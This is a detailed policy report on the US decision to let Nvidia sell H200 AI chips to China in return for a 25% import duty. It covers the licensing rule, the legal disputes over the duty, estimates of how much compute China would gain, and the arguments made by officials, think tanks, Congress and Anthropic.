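# Trump's December 2025 approval of Nvidia H200 chip exports to China: the dispute and its outcome

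## What was approved and how the 25% payment works

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The H200 is a data centre processor, which AI companies buy by the thousand to train models on data and to run the finished models for users, known as inference. Until then, US export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or users, had blocked sales of the H200 to China. Nvidia shipped some of the chips in 2026 but had stopped by November, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

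Trump announced the approval on Truth Social, writing that he had informed China's leader, Xi Jinping, and that "President Xi responded positively!" His post put the payment at "$25%", and a White House official confirmed that he meant 25%, according to the report on LexisNexis. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, reported that the permission did not cover the two chip generations after the H200's, Blackwell and Rubin. Reuters added that Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel would get the same terms and that the Commerce Department was still working out the details. Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons. He did not specify how many chips could be sold, the conditions of sale, or what sum the 25% applied to.

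### The controls before the H200

The Biden administration introduced the chip controls in October 2022 in response to China's advances in AI, and Washington has widened them several times since, according to *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. US officials feared the Chinese military would use the chips. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H200 but has far less processing power.

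In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well, then reversed the decision three months later, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts. The halt led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had a market for, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing.

In August 2025 Trump made the reopening conditional on Nvidia and AMD handing over 15% of their revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) described the deal at the time as still theoretical, with the Commerce Department working on the legal details, and it seems never to have got further. According to the newsletter *THE AGENDA* (Bardella, 2026), which cites the transcript, Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026 that the administration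 had expected the 15% and that Nvidia had paid none of it. *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (News Made Clear, 2026) quotes Teter as having told officials that "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" to require the payment. By late October 2025 Nvidia had made only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, so 15% would have come to about $7.5 million. The episode explains why the government wrote the H200 charge into customs law instead of relying on a promise.

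Nvidia wanted to sell China a better chip than the H20, and on its August 2025 earnings call it pressed Washington to approve Blackwell, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. That autumn the administration refused to let it sell even the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The H200 became the compromise. It is a generation behind what American customers were buying, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated its performance at almost six times the H20's, according to TechInformed.

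### The licensing rule of 15 January 2026

After Trump's post, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and runs export controls, still had to change the regulations. It did so with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Previously, BIS reviewed applications to ship the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused unless they saw a special reason to approve. Under the new rule, they judge each application on its merits, so an exporter can meet every condition and still be refused. Applications without the required certifications are still reviewed under the presumption of denial.

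Two technical limits decide which chips qualify. Total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance, or TPP, must be below 21,000. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's raw power, and the formula appears in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the text of a proclamation that Trump signed the day before the rule took effect:

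TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure includes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros and doubles its nominal speed. The legal definition excludes sparsity, which leaves 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8, for the 8-bit length, gives a TPP of 15,832, about three-quarters of the limit. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. If sparsity counted, the TPP would be 31,664 and the H200 would fall well outside the rule. Memory bandwidth is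 4,800 gigabytes per second, also about three-quarters of what the rule allows.

The exporter must then supply nine certifications, one of which caps the volume. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers for domestic use, counted from the chip's first American delivery to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s, for instance, Nvidia could export up to 500,000. The rule's legal text measures volume in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), while its preamble counts product shipped, but both give the same limit for the H200 because every H200 has the same TPP. The count starts from the chip's launch in 2024, so old American sales raise the limit as much as new ones do.

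Other certifications protect American supply. The exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, not just the H200. It must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

The longest group of conditions concerns the buyer. Military, military-intelligence and weapons users, and companies on US blacklists, may not receive the chips or rent their computing power remotely. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and guards the building, and must list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries or territories. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to a user whom the application did not disclose. Much of this information comes from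 the Chinese buyer and reaches BIS through the exporter. BIS has committed to routinely checking the relevant parts, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country, do the testing there and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the purpose as verifying "performance and security". But the legal text requires the laboratory to confirm that processing power, memory and connection speeds match the application, and does not mention a search for security flaws.

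### How the government collects its 25%

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still applies to H200s shipped to China from anywhere else and to sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries. The chip manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to travel through the United States to qualify for the easier review.

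The proclamation of 14 January imposes a 25% duty on chips that enter the United States before being re-exported, and the duty took effect on the same day as the BIS rule. Formally, it applies to imports of certain advanced chips from any country, but the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial uses, the public sector, and any other use the Commerce Secretary considers helpful to the domestic technology supply chain. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for re-export. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* concludes that other chips would be unlikely to incur it.

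TSMC makes the chip, and the importer brings it into the United States and pays the duty. The laboratory then tests a sample, and the chip goes on to China if BIS has granted a licence. The duty is 25% of the chip's value at import, so it would be $5,000 on a chip with a customs value of $20,000. Importers can ordinarily reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback. The proclamation excludes drawback, without which the government could have had to return the money.

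The duty applies only within two narrow performance brackets. White & Case inferred that they describe the H200 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, and the H200's specifications bear this out:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Import duty, first bracket | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
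| Import duty, second bracket | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The proclamation's criteria fit the H200 so closely that they exclude Nvidia's older H100, which has the same TPP but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 gigabytes per second. On paper, an exporter could seek a licence for the H100 under the same rule and owe nothing under the proclamation. This difference in treatment makes more sense if the proclamation was meant to carry out the December announcement than if it was a general measure against foreign chips.

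### Whether the duty is lawful

The government used this indirect route because two laws are obstacles to a direct charge. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" filing a licence application or the government's processing of it. Officials knew of the constitutional problem from the start. In December 2025 they were considering legal structures that would avoid the appearance of an export tax, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Asianet Newsable relayed.

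Their answer was to charge a duty when the chips are imported. Customs collects the money instead of BIS, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The legality of this arrangement is unsettled. The fullest neutral treatment is *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), published in March by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. It describes the duty's legality as debatable under Section 232 and the fee ban, and uncertain under the Export Clause. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, considers the charge an unlawful fee and an unauthorised tax, and thinks it may also breach the Export Clause. Dong is a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group on technology safety.

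The government can argue that the duty does not violate the Export Clause because it is charged when chips enter the United States, not when they leave. It can add that a chip made in an American factory could go to China without the duty, and that some imports for domestic use might conceivably be subject to it. The Supreme Court has upheld general taxes that fall on exporters among others. But it has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports, because these burdened the act of exporting even though they did not fall on the goods. The H200 duty looks closer to the taxes the Court struck down, since the chips would have no reason to enter the United States if BIS did not require the test. The Court also permits fees for government services, but the duty does not resemble one, because it rises with the chip's value and a private laboratory does the testing and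 charges its own fees.

The scope of the fee ban depends on how broadly "in connection with" is read. Opponents say the phrase covers any charge that serves as the price of a licence, whichever agency collects it. Defenders reply that the duty arises under a different statute and does not depend on a licence application. No court appears to have interpreted the provision. Dong expects BIS to invoke national security and ask judges to stay out, but argues that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a clear prohibition.

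The government has solid support for the claim that Section 232 authorises tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, on emergency economic powers, does not authorise them, and observed that Section 232 does. But this tariff is a poor match for the problem it is meant to address. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, yet the proclamation exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use and taxes the ones that are passing through. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the statute allows. Opponents could also cite Teter's testimony of December 2026 as evidence that the motive was revenue, whereas Section 232 is a national security law. By Bardella's account, Teter told the committees that Trump had discussed different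 percentages directly with Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the reason given for the H200 charge was to bring more money to the Treasury.

No one appears to have challenged the duty itself in court by early December 2026. In the closest case, filed in Delaware in January, two Nvidia shareholders asked only for company records (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Nvidia and AMD have little to gain from suing, because a government that lost its 25% could stop granting licences. Dong lists others who might qualify to sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers, and states that collect less tax when Nvidia's profits fall. As long as none of them sues, Congress's response may determine in practice whether the arrangement stands, according to the Congressional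 Research Service.

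## The case for selling: the administration and Nvidia

The administration approved the H200 weeks after refusing to let Nvidia export the B30A. It wanted revenue from the 25% charge, but it also had other reasons for allowing the sale. Officials and Nvidia argued that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already had comparable products, and that selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They also pointed out that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and expected the trade to bring in money and help relations with Beijing.

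### Huawei's comparable systems

Trump approved the sale after concluding that it carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with similar performance, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market with them and overwhelming Huawei.

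*Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a longer extract of the story on Climateer Investing, gives the two findings behind the decision. Officials judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

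Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, made a similar argument at a House hearing in January 2026. When a Democrat asked whether China could use H200s for nuclear weapon design and military logistics, he replied, "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these" (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

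Huawei's 910C is weaker than the H200, but not drastically. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The practical gap is probably wider, because Huawei's chips are less reliable and their software malfunctions more often. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100, which has the same processing power as the H200.

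Defenders of the sale accept that Huawei's 910C is inferior to the H200 but argue that Huawei competes with whole systems. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. It cites Huawei's CloudMatrix and its Atlas 950, an 8,192-chip system planned for 2026 that would have 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's next system. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the same argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel said the 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied, "They use twice as many." He argued that China has enough spare energy to run more of the less efficient chips, and said Huawei had already shipped "millions".

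Cheap power helps only if there are enough chips to use it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected in a 2025 committee letter that CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 only by using more than five times as many chips. Each CloudMatrix system uses 384 chips, so a million 910Cs would make about 2,600 systems. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable systems.

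The argument therefore depends on how many chips Huawei can produce, and the administration's own figures had risen sharply. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Zafar in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. "A few million" in 2026 would be at least ten times as many. JP Morgan, cited by Tom's Hardware, forecast much slower growth, though it counted dies, the pieces of silicon that go into chips, rather than finished chips.

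| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | – |
| Officials, as Climateer Investing quotes Bloomberg | – | "a few million" |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| JP Morgan, in dies | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 |

Memory is the main reason to doubt the highest figure. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. The administration had some support on processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that by the end of 2025 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity to no longer limit Huawei's output. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the same firm expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished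 chips that year. Huang told Patel that China had "plenty" of memory, but he was referring to HBM2, an older type. Moolenaar added that the 910C's critical parts had come from Taiwan and South Korea, which makes past output a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make alone.

Even if the administration's figure was right, Huawei would still be a small producer. By the Council on Foreign Relations' numbers, two million Huawei chips in 2026 would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, so three million would supply roughly 6%. The Institute for Progress estimated that China's total AI chip output in 2026 would be 1–2% of US production if controls on chipmaking equipment held. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

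The officials were probably right about what a single Huawei system can do, but that is a poor guide to China's total computing power. How much this weakens their case depends on the risk. Huang told Patel that China had already passed the "threshold" of compute needed to train a model that can find serious software flaws. Patel answered that there is no such threshold, because any extra compute lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it. Kratsios's reply at the hearing holds for a military task that a few existing clusters can handle, but not for training and running the largest models, which depends on total computing power.

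### Keeping China on American technology

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had argued since the summer of 2025 that selling older chips to China would hurt Huawei. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) quotes him as saying of the H20 in July that "we can deprive Huawei" of a larger market share. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, White House spokesman Kush Desai spoke of ensuring "the dominance of the American tech stack", meaning the layers, from chips to software, on which developers build AI.

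The most important layer for this argument is CUDA, the Nvidia software that developers use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. ITIF argues that switching between them causes costly delays, so developers who have left CUDA may not want to return. Huang told Patel that China has half the world's AI developers and contributes more open models, which anyone can download and run, than any other country. He argued that if those models come to run best on Huawei's chips, buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East will have a reason to choose Huawei too. He said DeepSeek launching on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

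Patel doubted that the lock-in is so strong. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and years of selling Teslas and iPhones in China did not stop Chinese rivals from overtaking them there. Huang replied that switching chips takes a lot of work, whereas anyone can buy a different make of car next time. A rich American laboratory can afford to rewrite its software for several kinds of chip, but a small company in another country may use whatever works at once. Huang's worry about exports mainly concerns these small companies, though Huawei would still need enough chips to supply them.

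The claim about revenue also depends on the assumption that a Chinese company that buys an H200 would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip. ITIF makes that assumption when it writes that exports will "divert funds from Chinese competitors to U.S. companies" and pay for research into the next generation of American chips. The Institute for Progress rejects it, arguing that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, so Huawei can sell everything it produces whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Imported H200s would then add to China's supply without replacing Huawei chips. Beijing can also protect demand for Huawei's chips by requiring state bodies to buy them and restricting foreign ones. The institute expected Chinese chipmakers to keep expanding regardless, and cited a forecast that SMIC would increase its production of Ascend dies about 2.75-fold during 2026.

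The Institute for Progress acknowledges that a complete ban could help Huawei in one way. If Nvidia's chips were unavailable, Beijing might direct Huawei's limited supply to DeepSeek, whose engineers are better placed than government users to improve Huawei's software. Chinese authorities had already pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei's chips, which led to a failed training run. The think tank takes this as a sign that Chinese developers will help Huawei whatever Washington does, and adds that better software helps little without enough chips to run it on.

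For 2026, the view that imports add to supply is stronger, because Nvidia can take little revenue from Huawei while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Defenders of the sales can reply that, with the Chinese market to itself, Huawei can earn money and attract developers now, then build more chips later. Epoch AI does expect the memory shortage to ease by 2030. But by the time Huawei can no longer sell every chip it makes, the H200 will be an old chip that few developers want.

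This argument is also in tension with the claim that Huawei's systems are already comparable. Patel asked Huang how Nvidia could expect to beat Huawei with better chips if China would make the same progress without them. Huang answered that buyers take what they can get when nothing better is available, and that Nvidia's advantage is that its chips are easier to program. That makes the two claims compatible, but it also means an H200 is worth more to a Chinese developer than the hardware comparison implies. Huang acknowledged that selling chips would increase China's computing power, saying "Of course we're going to send them compute," but argued that the benefits to American technology were worth it.

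Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the idea that sales would discourage Chinese competitors a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Four days after the announcement, Sacks himself expressed doubts, saying in an interview that the plan had been to take market share from Huawei by selling "lagging" chips, but that "the Chinese government has figured that out", according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. If Beijing could decide how many H200s its companies bought, it could let them buy enough to ease their chip shortage and still reserve customers for Huawei.

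### An older chip

Officials also defended the sale by citing its limits. The Star reported that Kratsios called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said the controls still protected the "crown jewel technologies", Blackwell and Rubin. He also cited the volume cap and the exclusion of Chinese companies' data centres abroad. According to a story quoted by Climateer Investing, the White House estimated that American buyers would have an 18-month advantage in the chips available to them. Huang agreed in his interview with Patel that the United States should have the best chips, have the most of them and get them first.

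The advantage over the H200 should grow with each new generation of chips for American customers, provided the administration does not change the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia cannot design a better chip to fit within the performance limits.

An older chip can still be very useful, however. Huang told Patel that "today's models are largely trained on Hopper", the H200's generation, to show that China could manage with its own less advanced factories. If Hopper chips were good enough to train the leading models of early 2026, the H200 was suboptimal only in comparison with Blackwell. It was also better than anything Huawei planned to release before the last quarter of 2027, according to the Institute for Progress. The ban on Blackwell preserves an American lead in quality, but China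 can compensate by buying more H200s, so the volume cap matters at least as much as the chip's age.

### Money, jobs and relations with Beijing

Nvidia's public case was mainly economic. On the day of the announcement, the company said the decision would "support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America" and that selling the H200 to customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (Fox Business, *Trump greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China, touts 25% US share*). In January a spokesperson was sharper, saying that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" on US blacklists, and that America should want its industry to compete for approved business, "supporting real jobs for real Americans" (Axios, *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, 2026).

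Huang valued China's data centre market at $50 billion in 2025, but analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the H200 could earn about $10 billion a year there, according to Transport Topics. A 25% charge on that would bring the government at most $2.5 billion a year. The effect on jobs is harder to judge because Nvidia's statements gave no number. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the sales would help Nvidia's designers and researchers in the United States more than American factory workers.

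ITIF thought the administration was right to allow the sales but wrong to take a share of them. It argued that if the purpose is to help American chipmakers earn money in China and spend it on research, a 25% fee works against that purpose, especially when Beijing is giving its own chipmakers tens of billions of dollars. It wanted the administration to use trade talks to secure American chipmakers' access to the Chinese market instead.

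Price comparisons support the objection that the Treasury's revenue from the charge would come at the expense of competing with Huawei. The Institute for Progress calculated that, per dollar, the H200 offers about 16% more processing power and 32% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. If Nvidia raised its price by 25% to cover the charge, the H200 would fall about 7% behind in processing power per dollar and lead by only about 6% in bandwidth per dollar. If Nvidia absorbed the cost instead, it would have less to spend on research.

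The diplomatic argument appears more in accounts of Trump's motives than in official statements. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* connects the sale to the trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea in October 2025. Earlier that year China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers depend on, and the shortage temporarily halted some American factories. In December the two countries were still negotiating the details of new Chinese export licences, and the leaders planned to meet four times in 2026, so Trump had reason to avoid a quarrel.

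Ryan Hass, a former US diplomat at the Brookings Institution, called the decision "unconscionable" for anyone who sees AI superiority as the measure of dominance, but he thought Trump cared more about business opportunities and avoiding conflict. The sale made sense given those priorities. It may not have been the concession Beijing wanted most, however. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies said that Xi really wanted looser controls on chipmaking tools, which would let China make its own advanced chips.

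## The case against selling: Congress, China hawks and Anthropic

Opponents of the sale mostly agreed that the H200 was an older chip, but this did not reassure them, because developers can train the same models by linking thousands of older chips, though at greater expense. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argued that chips were the only part of AI in which the United States had a clear lead. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he wrote that China matched or surpassed the United States in everything else, including data, talent and electricity generation.

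Compute is useful for more than training. Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, and that a company with more chips can also serve more customers and reinvest the revenue. He concluded that the number of chips China could buy mattered far more than which chips it bought.

### How much compute the H200 would add

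The Institute for Progress published a detailed estimate on 7 December 2025, the day before Trump's post. It compared the H200 with the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, by working out what a Chinese developer would pay for a training cluster as powerful as an American one. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits and an H200 server performs 16 quadrillion, so the Chinese developer needs 2.25 servers for every American one. H200 servers are cheaper, and at the rental prices the institute used, the 2.25 servers cost only 23% more. But they also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.5 times as much energy. The institute's assumptions about each item's share of the total give this comparison:

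| Cost (B300 cluster = 100) | B300 cluster | Equally powerful H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Networking | 19 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

The H200 cluster costs about 45% more (the institute says around 50%), so a dollar spent on H200s buys about 70% as much training compute. The institute expected the Chinese government to cover part of the difference.

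These figures assume that both chips calculate in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can also calculate in FP4, which uses 4 bits and triples the B300's speed. If American developers trained their models in FP4, matching a B300 cluster with H200s would cost about five times as much. The institute knew of no leading developer that had yet used FP4's extra speed for training at scale, though it thought some might in 2026.

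Nvidia advertised Blackwell as having 30 times the H200's inference performance. The institute cut this to 1.7 times after correcting for Blackwell's use of FP4 (a factor of 2), the comparison with poorly connected H200s (3.5), and the H200's lower price (2.5). The second correction is the least certain, because it relies on a way of linking up to 256 Hopper chips that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told the institute that without such links, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as the H200 for serving a typical large model to users at normal commercial speed.

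The institute then estimated how many times more AI compute the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026:

| US lead in compute produced in 2026 | Blackwell at FP8 | Blackwell at FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The report's summary gives a single range of 1.2 to 6.7 times for unlimited exports, covering both formats. The body gives each format its own range, but one sentence assigns the lower range to FP4. That must be a mistake, since FP4 helps the country with more Blackwells. Within each range, the result depends mainly on how many H200s China would want.

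The drop slightly overstates the effect of exports, because the top row assumes no smuggling and the bottom row assumes that China also smuggles in some Blackwells. Phillips-Robins added that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many H200s would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. He thought the United States would keep a large advantage in that case and lose it only if the administration approved millions. He considered it quite possible that sales to China would be slow and small, because the administration had promised Gulf states millions of chips in May 2025 and then taken six months to approve 35,000.

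### The volume cap

The January 2026 rule limited exports of each chip to half its cumulative US sales. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow exports equal in computing power to almost 900,000 H200s. It used Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and estimated that two million of them were H200s. It assigned 85% of those, or 1.7 million, to American customers, based on the US share of AI computing power outside China. Half of that is 850,000 H200s, and AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of another 40,000.

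McGuire arrived at about one million H200s because he counted all two million as American sales. The cap could be much higher, since the H100 also meets the rule's technical limits. CNAS assumed that officials would approve only the chips on which they could collect the 25%, but calculated that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials approved every eligible chip.

CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the full quota would more than triple China's new supply. That increase would reduce the 21-fold US lead estimated by the Institute for Progress to about sixfold. By this rough calculation, which combines two sets of estimates and ignores smuggling, the cap would prevent near-parity but still eliminate most of the US lead.

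CNAS noted that American compute had been growing about threefold a year, so exports under a fixed cap would matter less over time, and it expected US sales of the H200 to have almost stopped. It worried more that Nvidia would use the rule as an opening to sell better chips. McGuire calculated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that applying the same 50% formula to Blackwell could allow 2.5 million GB300s into China in 2027, increasing the compute China installed that year by more than 1,000% compared with relying on its own chips. The rule does not permit this, but the administration can rewrite it at any time.

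### Whether the safeguards could work

Opponents also argued that selling chips to China would leave fewer for everyone else. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips, and similar packaging and manufacturing processes. The Institute for Progress pointed out that a silicon wafer yields more compute when made into Blackwell chips than into Hopper chips like the H200, so switching production to the H200 would reduce the world's total compute. It did not expect Nvidia to switch much production, because Blackwell probably earns more per wafer.

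The rule requires exporters to certify that their sales will not leave American customers short of chips, but CNAS doubted that anyone could honestly promise this. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. The certification also does not protect buyers in allied countries.

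A false certification would be hard to expose. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that an American company whose order arrived late might complain to BIS, but would have to show that exports caused the delay. Chip factories have no reason to report how they divide their capacity, and BIS cannot see their order books.

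The three think tanks' analysts said the conditions on Chinese buyers were even weaker. Once the chips are in China, BIS depends on the buyer to keep the military from using them. McGuire noted that the most likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. CNAS cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to help the security services, so a cloud company that promised BIS it would screen its customers might have to break that promise.

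BIS can threaten to refuse further licences, but IAPS doubted that this would deter a company that had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips in one order. The H200 also cannot be switched off remotely. Renting out computing power is harder to police than moving chips because nothing physical changes hands, and CNAS thought it virtually impossible to keep banned users from getting access through rentals. CNAS saw more promise in technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia was reportedly developing.

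McGuire concluded that the conditions would block most or all exports if officials applied them faithfully, and would not address the risks if officials applied them loosely. The first point supports the administration more than he allowed, because officials who could refuse almost any export could at least have controlled the volume. He objected that the decision would rest on the administration's willingness to refuse, and Trump had just announced that he wanted the sales.

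A smuggling case showed that even a complete ban had been difficult to enforce. On 8 December 2025, the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department unsealed a prosecution in Texas called Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston-area businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to charges over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors also charged two other men, and said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.

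The timing was awkward for the administration because its prosecutors were describing the chips as vital to military power while the president was agreeing to sell them. The two positions did not conflict legally, since exporting an H200 without a licence remained a crime. IAPS's estimate of the most that the 25% charge could raise implies a price of about $30,000 a chip. At that price, $160 million would buy little more than 5,000 chips, under 1% of what the cap would later allow. Larger cases followed. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), prosecutors in 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

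### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publicly opposed the sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that "it would be a big mistake to ship these chips" and that the decision had "incredible national security implications", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He compared the sales to supplying North Korea with nuclear arms. He accepted that the H200 was not Nvidia's latest chip but said it was better than what China could already get, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like*.

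Amodei had made this argument before the H200 decision, in remarks quoted by 404 Media. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips, but it was unclear whether any Chinese company would. If the next few years mattered that much, a temporary shortage in China would be worth preserving even if China eventually made its own chips.

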